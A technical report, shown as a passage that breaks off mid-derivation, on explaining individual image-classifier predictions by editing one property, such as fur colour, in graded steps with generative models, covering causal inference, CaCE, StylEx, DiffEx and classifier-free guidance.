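# Explaining a Classifier's Individual Predictions with Graded Edits from a Generative Model

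## The question and the causal ideas behind it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples, so there is no written rule for a user to look up. Explaining an individual prediction means finding out what about that particular picture led to its class. One way to do this is to change a single nameable feature of the picture, leave the rest alone, and run the classifier again. Generative image editors, which rewrite a photograph according to a text instruction, have made such experiments practical for features like fur colour. Some editors can also make the change in small steps, with a prediction recorded at each step.

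A classifier with two classes, cat and dog, correctly labels a photograph of a light-furred dog. Would it still label it "dog" if only the fur were darker? If the training pictures contained only dark cats and light dogs, the network could have learned to separate them by colour alone, and it would then misclassify a black dog. Penzel and Denzler's *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (a 2025 preprint, published at the computer-vision conference WACV in 2026) introduces a method for answering such questions, using this example and three networks trained on different mixtures of fur colour.

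The network returns a number for each class, and a standard last step turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. With two classes, the prediction changes when the share for "cat" crosses the decision threshold of one half. An edit that raised this share from 0.05 to 0.45 would change the output substantially but leave the predicted class the same. It is therefore useful to record the output as well as the class.

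Fur colour is a property, meaning a feature of the input that a person can name. Penzel and Denzler treat a picture as a possibly infinite collection of such properties. The animal's species is also a property, and it is the one the classifier is supposed to extract. Properties may be dependent because one causes another, or merely because they occur together in the pictures that were collected.

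The question about the dog calls for a local explanation, which accounts for a model's output on one input. A global explanation describes how the model treats a whole class or dataset. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, consider global explanations more informative for judging a model's overall robustness and deciding whether to deploy it. Penzel and Denzler worry that a global finding may not hold for the case at hand. Hair colour may influence an age classifier in general but not affect its prediction for someone whose hair is under a hat, or whose wrinkles outweigh it. Many local methods produce a map of the image regions that mattered, but a bright patch over the dog's back does not show whether the colour, texture or outline of the fur was responsible.

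### Association, intervention and counterfactual

It would be easier to skip the editing, run the classifier over a few thousand existing photographs and see whether it answers "cat" more often when the fur is dark. The trouble with this shortcut is a general one. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels:

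- Association is about what seeing one thing tells us about another, written $P(y \mid x)$. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss as well.
- Intervention is about what happens when somebody sets $x$, written $P(y \mid do(x))$. What if the shop doubles the price? Old sales figures cannot answer this in general, since earlier price rises came with market conditions of their own.
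- Counterfactual questions look back at a case that has already run its course, written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$: given that $x'$ and $y'$ in fact happened, how likely is it that $y$ would have happened under $x$? Was it the aspirin that stopped this headache?

The *do* operator is defined within a structural causal model. The model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes it from its causes and from background factors outside the model. Intervening on $X$ means replacing its function with a constant $x$ and leaving every other function unchanged.

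Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an invented example in which different levels of the hierarchy lead to opposite conclusions about a drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps these patients and harms everybody else. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors usually prescribe the drug when they see it. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not, but the drug appears beneficial because resistant patients are more likely to receive it. If a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if the official withheld it from everyone.

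The same problem can arise with fur colour in place of the drug. If most dark animals in a photo collection are cats, a classifier that uses only the ears will still predict "cat" more often for animals with dark fur. Statistics from existing photos would then suggest that the classifier relies on fur colour, even though it does not.

Even a perfect experiment does not always show what would have happened to an individual under a different treatment. Bareinboim and colleagues compare two worlds in which a randomised trial would find that a treatment has no effect on survival. In the first, the treatment does nothing. In the second, it saves half of the patients, who would have died without it, and kills the other half, who would have lived. The trial data are identical, but a treated patient who died would also have died without the treatment in the first world, and would have lived without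 it in the second.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in their Causal Hierarchy Theorem that this is the normal situation. For almost every structural causal model (all but a set of measure zero), full knowledge of one of the three levels leaves some questions at a higher level open. There are exceptions, for instance where the relations are deterministic. Additional assumptions, such as a known causal diagram, can sometimes make these questions answerable, but more data of the same kind cannot.

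Penzel and Denzler place their method of editing a photograph on the level of intervention. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, place the same operation on the counterfactual level, because it concerns one specific image and must keep everything about that image the same except the chosen attribute. They regard this as harder than generating new images with the attribute set to a given value.

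The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because the procedure has two steps, editing the picture and running the network on the result. The network's output is a fixed function of the pixels, so anyone can run it again on a changed version of the same picture, which is impossible with the dead patient. For the editing step, the counterfactual reading looks strictly correct. The dog in this photograph was not dark, so an editing model can only estimate how the photograph would have looked if it had been, using what it learned from other images. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge this limit.

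### What causes what in a trained classifier

Penzel and Denzler draw a structural causal model that covers training as well as prediction. Somebody selects training pictures from a wider population, guided by the labels $Y$, cat or dog, so the sample is not random. An optimiser turns the sample into weights $\theta$, the numbers that define the network $F_\theta$. After training, the weights and the dog's photograph fully determine the output $\hat{Y}$.

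The diagram includes two properties of a new picture, the true label $Y$ and the property of interest $X$, here fur colour. An arrow from $Y$ to $\hat{Y}$ must exist for any network that beats guessing on unseen pictures, since the network was trained to predict $Y$. $X$ and $Y$ may also be connected, either causally or through how the sample was collected. Whether an arrow runs from $X$ to $\hat{Y}$ is unknown. Even a strong correlation between $X$ and $Y$ in the training data does not guarantee one, because the optimiser may not have found weights that exploit it.

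The method tests only for this arrow from fur colour, $X$, to the classifier's output, $\hat{Y}$. Setting $do(X = x)$ removes the dependence of fur colour on species, so the dog's coat darkens but it remains a dog. If the edit changed nothing else, the colour caused any change in $\hat{Y}$.

### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The literature on explaining classifiers uses "counterfactual" in two senses. In Pearl's sense, a researcher chooses a change, such as making the fur black, and then observes how it affects the output. A counterfactual explanation starts from a desired output, such as "cat", and the researcher searches for an altered input that produces it, usually the nearest one.

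*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper on automated decisions and European data-protection law, defined the term *counterfactual explanation*. The ideal explanation changes the input values as little as possible and describes the closest possible world in which the person would have received a different score. It requires no knowledge of cause and effect. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues pursue the same aim for images in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). They look for the smallest change to an image that would flip the prediction, and add a penalty that keeps the result close to the original.

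Philosophers distinguish interventions from backtracking counterfactuals, and the distinction fits this difference fairly well. An intervention breaks one causal law and leaves the background conditions unchanged, so the fur turns black whatever genes the dog has. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the laws and supposes that the background conditions were different. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) formalizes the contrast as one between changing the model's functions and adjusting its latent variables. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) connects nearest-input explanations with backtracking, because both work back from an outcome to what would have had to be different. It makes an exception for advice to people on how to get a better decision, because acting on the advice changes the inputs from outside, which is an intervention.

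For the light-furred dog, a nearest-input search may return a picture with pointed ears and fur as light as before. This result is true of the classifier but does not show whether fur colour matters. The search may also have more than one answer. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which altering either of two features is enough, so the full explanation is an "or" statement that covers all the closest inputs with a different prediction. Dash and colleagues add that images found in this way are found without regard to the causal structure among attributes, and they doubt whether they should be called "counterfactual". To learn whether a particular property matters, and to be able to find that it does not, one has to set that property and observe the classifier's output.

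### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues quantified this idea, at first for whole classes of images. They use the word "concept" for what this report calls a property. Their motivating example is a dataset in which the presence of cars and bicycles has a correlation of 0.8, and a classifier that recognises bicycles without relying on cars. Editing out the cars would leave its output for "bicycle" practically unchanged, but a method that relies on correlation may still include cars in its explanation. This is confounding, in which an effect is attributed to a concept but is caused by something correlated with it.

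For a concept $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), a classifier $f$ and a process $g$ that generates images $I$, the causal concept effect is

$$\text{CaCE}(C, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)].$$

This quantity is the average output when the concept is put into every image, minus the average output when it is taken out of every image. Statisticians call it the average treatment effect. Without the two *do* operators, the formula gives the difference between the average outputs on images that happen to have the concept and on images that happen to lack it. Goyal and colleagues call this ConExp and use it as a baseline. Their other baseline, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), scores a concept from the network's internal representations and also relies on correlation.

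The formula requires pairs of images that differ only in the concept. When experimenters draw the images themselves, they can make such pairs exactly. For other images, Goyal and colleagues train a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model with two parts. An encoder compresses an image into a distribution over short lists of numbers, called latent vectors, and a decoder builds an image from such a list. In the conditional version they use, both parts also receive the class and concept labels, so one can change the concept label and keep the rest.

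They obtain image pairs from it in two ways. In Dec-CaCE, the decoder generates two images from one random latent vector, one with the concept on and one with it off. In EncDec-CaCE, the encoder compresses a real image and the decoder rebuilds it with the concept label flipped. In both cases, the estimate is the average difference between the classifier's outputs on the two images in a pair.

To test the estimates, Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers on data with a bias of known strength. In BARS, the classifier tells horizontal from vertical bars, and the concept is the colour red. In COCO-Miniplaces, it tells bathrooms from showers, which are easy to confuse, and the concept is an object pasted into the scene. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, it tells women from men, and the concept is blonde hair. The true effect is known exactly for the two artificial datasets. For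 CelebA, the reference value comes from another generative model, StarGAN, so a matching estimate shows only that the two generative models agree.

| Dataset | Concept present in each class | Reference | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | ConExp | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARS | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| BARS | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BARS | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
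| COCO-Miniplaces | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| COCO-Miniplaces | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| CelebA | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The top row is the clearest evidence against relying on correlation, because the network ignores colour altogether and both baselines still report an influence. TCAV measures a different quantity from the other columns, so the pattern of its scores matters more than their exact size. In a further test with bars, 90% of the horizontal ones and 10% of the vertical ones were red. The network again learned to ignore colour, which shows that strongly biased training data does not always produce a biased network, but the TCAV score was still 1.0.

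Results were similar on a fourth dataset, handwritten digits in thirteen colours. Both VAE estimates were within 0.005 of the true effects, which ranged from 0.058 to 0.094, while the baselines gave estimates from about 0.12 to 0.16. Goyal and colleagues also used these digits for two sanity checks on the generator. A dummy concept unrelated to the digits should have no effect, and its estimated effect was 0.003. The digit's own label should have a large effect, and its estimated effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.2. They note that passing such checks does not make an estimate correct.

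EncDec-CaCE is the weak method in the table. It recovers about half of the true effect in the heavily biased versions of BARS and COCO-Miniplaces, and almost none in the third row. This is a problem for explaining single predictions, because EncDec-CaCE is the variant that starts from a real image.

Goyal and colleagues do apply CaCE to individual portraits. A classifier trained on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses gave one portrait of a woman with glasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman". When the VAE removed the glasses, the probability fell to 0.40, an effect of 0.48 for this image. But CaCE itself is the average of such differences, signs included, so opposite effects can cancel out, as they did in the trial of the treatment that saved half of its patients and killed the rest. If darker fur raised the probability of "cat" in half of the pictures and lowered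 it equally in the others, the average would be zero.

The other gap is that comparing "present" with "absent" leaves out the values in between. Goyal and colleagues extend their definition to concepts with several values, such as the thirteen colours, by comparing each value with a base value. That version doesn't order the values, so it doesn't describe what happens between them. In the supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler illustrate the problem with the dose of a drug. A moderate dose may help and a very high one may cancel the benefit, so anyone who compared only "none" with "very high" would conclude that the drug has no effect.

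They expect hair colour to behave similarly in an age classifier. As a young person's brown hair turns grey, the predicted age may rise, and once the hair is fully white the prediction may drop again, because young people dye their hair platinum blonde. Comparing only brown with white would then show little or no effect, even if the network responds strongly to grey. Penzel and Denzler therefore apply the change to one image in ordered steps and average the size of the change in the output per step. They present this score as an extension of CaCE to gradual interventions.

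## Finding properties worth testing

A graded edit series can only test a property that somebody has already named, such as fur colour. Penzel and Denzler count this among the limits of their method, though it also lets a user test any property, including one that the network turns out to ignore. Candidate properties can come from people who know the subject or the data, from statistics on labelled images, or from generative models that search for changes the classifier responds to.

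### Knowledge of the subject and the data

Finding a property worth testing can require specific knowledge of how a dataset was assembled, as one of Penzel and Denzler's experiments shows. The networks in the experiment distinguish melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, from nevi, which are harmless moles. The photographs come from the ISIC archive, which pools images from many independent research groups. One group had studied moles in children and had placed large, colourful patches on the skin beside them. Patches in the archive therefore go with healthy moles, and Penzel and Denzler tested whether networks had learned to treat a patch as a sign of health. Medical training alone would hardly suggest this test, since the patches are not part of the disease.

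Candidate properties can also come from labels and earlier research. For an age classifier trained on the CelebA portraits, Penzel and Denzler chose grey hair, which is negatively correlated with the label "young" in that dataset. For CLIP, a widely used network that matches images with text, they chose the orientation of an object, because earlier work had found an orientation bias in other image classifiers. Finding candidates this way takes almost no computing, but it misses biases that nobody suspects.

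### Statistical tests on labelled images

If the pictures carry labels for the property as well as for the class, one can look for dependence without editing anything. To keep fur colour apart from species, the test has to compare like with like: among cats alone, and among dogs alone, does the output still vary with fur colour? In the notation of the causal diagram, the null hypothesis is

$$\hat{Y} \perp X \mid Y,$$

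which means that for someone who knows the true class $Y$, the property $X$ carries no further information about the output $\hat{Y}$.

Penzel and Denzler ran such tests on their three cats-and-dogs networks. One had learned from the original photographs, one only from dark cats and light dogs, and one only from light cats and dark dogs. To label the fur, they asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, whether each animal had dark fur, and they checked this approach by hand. For the background, they averaged the brightness of the four corner pixels. No single test of conditional independence suits every kind of data, so they tried three. Partial correlation detects only linear relationships, while CMIknn and conditional HSIC can also detect nonlinear ones. The table gives the results at a significance level of 0.05.

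| Training data | Property | Partial correlation | CMIknn | Conditional HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Fur colour | dependent | dependent | not detected |
| Dark cats, light dogs | Fur colour | dependent | dependent | not detected |
| Light cats, dark dogs | Fur colour | dependent | dependent | not detected |
| Original photographs | Background | not detected | dependent | not detected |
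| Dark cats, light dogs | Background | dependent | dependent | not detected |
| Light cats, dark dogs | Background | dependent | dependent | not detected |

Conditional HSIC missed a dependence that almost certainly exists. The network trained on dark cats correctly classified 94% of test pictures with the same colour pattern as its training pictures, but only 46% of those with the opposite pattern. CMIknn detected dependence in all six cases, so it did not distinguish the networks. Penzel and Denzler take a majority vote of the tests, which indicates that all three networks use fur colour and only the two biased ones also use the background.

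The vote about the background may be misleading. Both the fur and the background are dark in a dim photograph, so the outputs of a network that relied on fur alone would still vary with the brightness of the background. This would happen even among cats, because the test holds only the species constant. A corner pixel may also belong to the animal rather than the background. A positive result is a good reason to put a property on the list, but only an edit can show whether the network uses it. The test also requires one label per picture for every property on the list, and it gives only a yes or no for the whole dataset.

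Penzel and Denzler also tried a search that needs no property labels, combining two existing methods. The first finds directions in a network's internal activity that suffice to reproduce its outputs, and ranks them by importance. The second matches each direction with the closest of 20,000 common English words. For the "cat" output of the network trained on dark cats, the most important direction matched "vehicles". The word "black" was among the five closest to the second direction, and "darkness" was among those for the third, whose importance was close to zero. For the network trained on dark dogs, "white" appeared in a similar way. Someone who didn't already know about the fur might overlook these words and test vehicles first.

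### Generators that follow the classifier

Generative models can produce candidate properties without a predefined list if the classifier guides the edits. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2020) is an early example. It conditions an image generator on the classifier output the user wants. Given one photograph, the generator produces a version for each of several target outputs, from a low probability of "cat" to a high one, and the viewer looks for whatever becomes more pronounced as the probability rises.

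The result looks like a graded edit series, but each step sets the classifier's output instead of a property. A plot of output against step would rise no matter what caused the change, so it could not be used as a response curve.

In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) instead train a generative model so that a few of its latent factors have a large causal influence on the classifier's output. Their method needs no labelled attributes or knowledge of what causes what, but it does need the classifier's gradient, which owners of commercial systems seldom share.

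*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) objects that a smooth transformation from one class to the other changes all relevant attributes at once. The paper's system, StylEx, breaks the change into parts. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A long list of numbers, called style coordinates, controls each StyleGAN2 image, and a single coordinate often controls one visible feature, such as whether a mouth is open.

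An ordinary StyleGAN2 may not reproduce the details that a particular classifier responds to, so Lang and colleagues bring the classifier into the training. An encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a vector, and the generator builds a copy $x'$ from this vector and the classifier's output $C(x)$. The training objective favours copies that look real and resemble the original. It also contains the term

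$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)],$$

which grows as the classifier's outputs on the copy and the original diverge. A generator that leaves out a small sign of disease therefore incurs a penalty if the classifier relies on that sign.

A procedure called AttFind then searches the style coordinates. To find attributes that make a picture more dog-like, it starts with images that the classifier does not label "dog" and proceeds as follows:

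1. Shift each coordinate up and down in every image, and record the change in the output for "dog".
2. Average these changes over the images, and put the coordinate and direction with the largest average on the list. Discard any coordinate that raises the average in both directions.
3. Remove the images in which the chosen coordinate had a large effect by itself.
4. Repeat with the remaining images until the list is full or no images are left.

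For a single photograph, a user can rank the listed coordinates by their effect on that picture, or combine them one at a time until the prediction flips. In one portrait that a classifier had labelled "old", the five strongest coordinates were not the ones with the largest average effect across photographs, so a global ranking would have been a poor guide.

Lang and colleagues tested how often changing at most ten coordinates could flip a classifier's prediction on 1,000 randomly chosen images. The success rate was 94% for a classifier of perceived age, 91% for one of diseased leaves and 100% for one of retinal scans. It was only 25% for a classifier of cats and dogs, where reaching 94% took 40 coordinates. When they left the classifier out of the generator's training, the success rate for retinal scans fell from 100% to zero because the generator produced only healthy retinas, while the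 rate for perceived age hardly changed. Including the classifier in training seems to matter most when the prediction depends on small details.

StylEx finds coordinates, but people still have to name them. In a user study, participants watched animations of two coordinates and matched those that showed the same one. They were right 93% of the time for cats and dogs and 98% for perceived age, so the main change is easy to recognise, though it may not be the only one. Researchers at Google have since applied StylEx to medical classifiers, which they freeze before training the generator. Their paper *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* covers, among others, a classifier that predicts race from chest X-rays. This ability is surprising, and it is hard to list in advance the properties the classifier might use.

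### Diffusion models

Newer methods use diffusion models, which turn noise into an image by removing a little of it at each step. In classifier guidance, the classifier's gradient corrects the model's estimate of the noise:

$$\hat{\epsilon}(x_t, t, y) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the unfinished image at step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's noise estimate, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets how much of the clean image remains at that step, and $y$ is the class the user wants. The gradient points towards pixel changes that would raise the probability of $y$.

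In the retinal-imaging study *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, eye specialists could hardly tell such images from real ones. But a realistic image can still contain several changes at once. The formula also relies on the classifier's gradients, which are unreliable on noisy, half-finished images because ordinary classifiers weren't trained on them. Oueslati and colleagues describe several ways around this. DiME estimates a clean image at every step and applies the classifier to that, which takes around 1,800 steps per explanation. DVCE needs only one pass and stabilises the gradient by projecting it.

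Oueslati and colleagues' own method, C-VCE, replaces the separate classifier with a concept bottleneck, a layer inside the diffusion model that predicts a set of named concepts from the noisy image and passes them to the part that estimates the noise. A user can switch a concept on or off at this layer. The model then redraws the picture, while a mask computed from gradients confines the change to the most relevant regions. They report that, on benchmarks such as CelebA, C-VCE flips predictions at least as often as methods with separate noisy-image classifiers, and its pictures stay closer to the original.

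C-VCE looks less useful for finding new candidate properties than its flip rates suggest. Concept bottlenecks usually learn from labelled concepts, so somebody has to list the concepts before training. The edits also reflect the classifier inside the generator, so a user who wants to explain another network would have to run that network on the edited pictures and see whether it responds to the same concepts.

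Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, get their list from a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. They give it a few pictures from the field in question, a description of the task and examples of the desired answer, and it returns a hierarchy of attributes. For faces, "mouth features" might branch into "beard" and "mustache", and "beard" into particular styles. Their method, DiffEx, scores an attribute $s$ by editing it into $N$ sample images and averaging the classifier's output:

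$$f(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(g(x_i, s)),$$

where $g$ is a text-guided image editor and $C$ the classifier's score. Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx uses a form of beam search. It scores the broadest groups, keeps a fixed number of the best that exceed a threshold, and adds their sub-features. A more specific combination survives only if it scores higher than the one from which it came.

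In DiffEx, a text instruction defines each edit and the classifier ranks the edits. Each top-ranked attribute therefore comes with a name and an instruction, which can be used to make a graded edit series. Kazimi and colleagues found, for example, that adding a collar made their cat-and-dog classifier much more likely to answer "dog". They suspect that dogs in the training pictures wore collars more often than cats did. A person listing the differences between cats and dogs could easily overlook something as small as a collar.

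The search can also miss attributes that matter. Kazimi and colleagues acknowledge that the vision-language model may leave some out, especially in specialised fields. Pruning may remove others, because it drops a broad group with a weak average effect along with all its sub-features.

Kazimi and colleagues also warn that some edits change more than the intended attribute. In a study with 50 participants, the average rating for how well the edits avoided unrelated changes was about 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. Kazimi and colleagues read this as a success, but the score is consistent with many unintended changes. In a second study, 35 participants were asked which attribute an edited bird picture illustrated, and they answered correctly 88% of the time with DiffEx and 77% with StylEx. But only the DiffEx pictures came with the name of the attribute, so we can't conclude much about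 the edits themselves from the difference.

### An audit of dermatology classifiers

In one study of skin cancer classifiers, a generator and human experts shared the work of finding candidate properties. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless spots that look like them. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), there were five, from academic research and consumer products. At the time, the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any image-based model for dermatology.

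The audit used ordinary clinical photographs as well as dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. A generative model altered these pictures to make similar ones that the classifier labeled differently. Dermatologists then compared the versions and identified the medically meaningful features that had changed. No one had to give the generator a list of features, and the doctors did not need to know how the networks worked.

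The comparison showed that the classifiers responded to some features that dermatologists use themselves, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. The classifiers also responded to features that should not affect the diagnosis, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. DeGrave and colleagues thus found a possible cause of error that an accuracy score would not reveal. If two cameras render the same mole in slightly different colours, a classifier could give different answers for the two photographs.

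Finding candidates this way takes specialists' time, because somebody with medical training has to look at the pictures. It also inherits a weakness of steered edits. If pigment, skin texture and colour balance all change at once, you can't tell from the new prediction how much each contributed. Colour balance is the easiest to test separately, since ordinary photo software can shift it in small steps without changing the shapes in the picture. Skin texture would need a more capable editor.

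### Why a search can point to the wrong property

Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, describe a general problem with methods that first look for a different answer and then inspect the features. Some features may change only because they make the true cause more likely. The explanation then confuses the cause with something that usually accompanies it.

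Suppose a network separates cats from dogs by fur colour alone, and a generator is asked to edit a picture of a light-furred dog so that the network classifies it as a cat. The generator has to darken the fur. If most dark animals in its training photographs have pointed ears, it will probably make the ears more pointed too, so that the result looks realistic. A person who compares the two pictures sees both changes and may well report the ears, which seem more cat-like than dark fur.

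The search suggested two properties the network might be using, fur color and ear shape, and two further edits would test them separately. If darkening only the fur changes the prediction to "cat", while making only the ears pointed has no effect on the output, the network is using fur color.

In search-based methods, a penalty on large changes helps remove superfluous ones like the ears, but the demand for realism works against it. C-VCE, for instance, aims to make minimal edits that also respect correlations between features. In *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) shift portraits towards a chosen attribute and observe that other attributes change too. They regard this as a merit because the faces stay closer to ones that really occur. They then estimate the attribute's necessity, which is how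 often removing it would reverse a favourable decision, and its sufficiency, which is how often adding it would reverse an unfavourable one. If a shift towards baldness also made the face look older, both scores for baldness would include part of the effect of age.

StylEx avoids much of this problem because it changes one coordinate at a time. Lang and colleagues note that the average change in the classifier's output may count as an estimate of an average causal effect. That is reasonable for the coordinate itself, but it is also the effect of "pointed ears" only if the coordinate changes nothing besides the ears.

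Testing one property at a time can miss the combined effects of several properties. When Kazimi and colleagues changed only the lip colour or only the eye makeup in a portrait, the predicted age hardly changed. When they changed both, the classifier rated the person as much younger. Testing each property in its own edit series would have ruled out both. If a search returns a picture with several changes and none of them has an effect by itself, a natural next step is to test them in pairs.

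"Fixed" can also be defined in different ways. In Parafita and Vitrià's version of an intervention, the causes of the chosen feature stay the same, but its effects may change with it. If they made a person older, the hair could turn grey too, and the classifier's response would reflect both changes. An edit that aged the face but kept the hair brown would instead measure the response to the face alone. Both versions are valid, but the edit instruction has to specify which one is meant. Fur colour is convenient here because little else about a dog's appearance depends on it.

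### Choosing a comparison property

A network's response to a change in fur colour is hard to judge without knowing how it responds to an edit that should not matter. Goyal and colleagues used an artificial dummy concept for this comparison. With ordinary photographs, the experimenter has to pick a real property, which may turn out to matter.

Penzel and Denzler chose the brightness of the background as the comparison property. In their example photograph of a dog, fur colour had a score (the average change in output per step) about 16 times as high as the background's in the network trained on the original photographs, and about 85 and 180 times as high in the two biased networks. The background scores were still statistically significant in all three networks. A comparison property will rarely produce no response at all, so it is more useful to measure how much larger the response to the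 property of interest is.

The background was harder to edit than the fur. When Penzel and Denzler asked an editing model to darken or brighten the background and leave the fur unchanged, the model sometimes altered the animal more than the background, and in one case it replaced the animal with a different one. When they repeated the experiment with ten dogs and ten cats, they instead used simple image processing that darkens or brightens the picture towards its edges. Averaged over the ten dogs, the network trained on the original photographs responded about half as strongly to this edit as to changes in fur colour. It even labelled some of the dogs as cats. Penzel and Denzler suspect that the shading also affected the animals.

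These results also conflict with the independence tests, in which the majority vote linked the background only to the two biased networks. On the dog photographs, darkening the background affected the unbiased network most. The tests cover a whole dataset and the edits cover a handful of pictures, so they could both be right, but background brightness is clearly not a safe example of a property that has no effect.

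A better candidate should be about equally common in every class of the training data, which rules out collars when the classes are cats and dogs. The edit should change roughly as much of the picture as the edit of interest, because a large visual change can move the output by itself. It should also leave the subject unchanged, which someone should check by looking at the pictures. Since the score is an average per step, both series need the same number of steps. The experimenter should choose the comparison property before seeing any results, because someone who tries enough edits can usually find one that doesn't affect the network's output.

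## Producing a graded series of edits

Once a property is on the list, the experimenter needs a series of pictures in which it changes gradually, such as the same dog with slightly darker fur in each. Penzel and Denzler make these pictures with a diffusion model that follows written instructions. They control the strength of the edit with a setting called the guidance scale, which was designed to improve generated pictures rather than to measure anything.

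### How a diffusion model makes a picture

During training, a program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a picture $x$ to get a noisy version $z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$. The factors $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the picture and how much noise go in. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to estimate the noise, usually with the help of a condition $c$ such as a caption. Training minimises the average squared error

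$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon\|^2\,\right].$$

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts part of this estimate at every step.

The noise estimate also approximates $-\sigma_t \nabla \log p(z_t \mid c)$, which guidance depends on. Removing the estimated noise therefore moves the picture towards ones that are more probable under condition $c$.

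The two most relevant editors, InstructPix2Pix and MGIE, run diffusion on a compressed version of the photograph produced by a variational autoencoder. This reduces computation, but the compression loses some detail, so even an edit meant to change nothing slightly alters the photograph.

### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, wanted the effect of classifier guidance without the extra classifier. Besides the problem with noisy images, they noted that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack, which computes pixel changes that cause a network to make errors. Guided images might therefore score well with classifiers partly because they exploit such errors.

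Ho and Salimans train a single network to estimate the noise both with and without the condition, by blanking out the condition at random during training. Bayes' rule says that $p(c \mid z) = p(z \mid c)\,p(c)/p(z)$. Taking logarithms and then gradients with respect to the picture $z$ gives

$$\nabla \log p(c \mid z) = \nabla \log p(z \mid c) - \nabla \log p(z).$$

The term $p(c)$ drops out because it doesn't depend on the picture. On the left is the gradient of a classifier, and on the right is a difference between two quantities that the network already estimates. Multiplying this difference by a scale $s$ and adding it to the estimate without the condition gives classifier-free guidance:

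$$\tilde{\epsilon}(z_t, c) = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing) + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)].$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for a blank condition. At $s = 0$ the condition has no influence, and at $s = 1$ the formula returns the network's ordinary estimate for that condition. Above 1, the program goes further in the same direction than the network's own estimate. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight $w$, where $s = 1 + w$.)

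If the estimates were exact, guidance would weight pictures roughly in proportion to $p(z)\,p(c \mid z)^s$. Suppose two pictures are equally probable in general, but one is three times as likely to fit the words "black fur". That picture gets three times the weight at $s = 1$, nine times at $s = 2$, and about 59,000 times at $s = 10$. Strongly guided pictures therefore match the text closely but vary little. Real estimates aren't exact, and Ho and Salimans point out that in general no actual classifier has the gradient that the formula implies.

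They also note that a step in the guided direction can't count as a gradient-based attack on an image classifier, since the formula contains no classifier gradient. This matters here because the edited pictures are then given to a classifier. If darker fur changes its prediction, the editor did not find that edit by searching for the classifier's weak points. *Generative Models* (2026) also gives a reason why the pictures tend to look better. A classifier can ignore most of an image and still identify the class, whereas the density $p(z \mid c)$ has to account for the whole image.

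### One scale for the instruction, one for the photograph

An editor has two conditions to satisfy, because the result should follow the instruction and still show the same dog. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022), in *InstructPix2Pix*, gave each condition its own scale. With $c_I$ for the photograph and $c_T$ for the instruction, the probability of an edited picture splits into three factors:

$$p(z \mid c_I, c_T) \propto p(z)\; p(c_I \mid z)\; p(c_T \mid c_I, z).$$

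The same step as before turns each factor into a term of the guidance formula:

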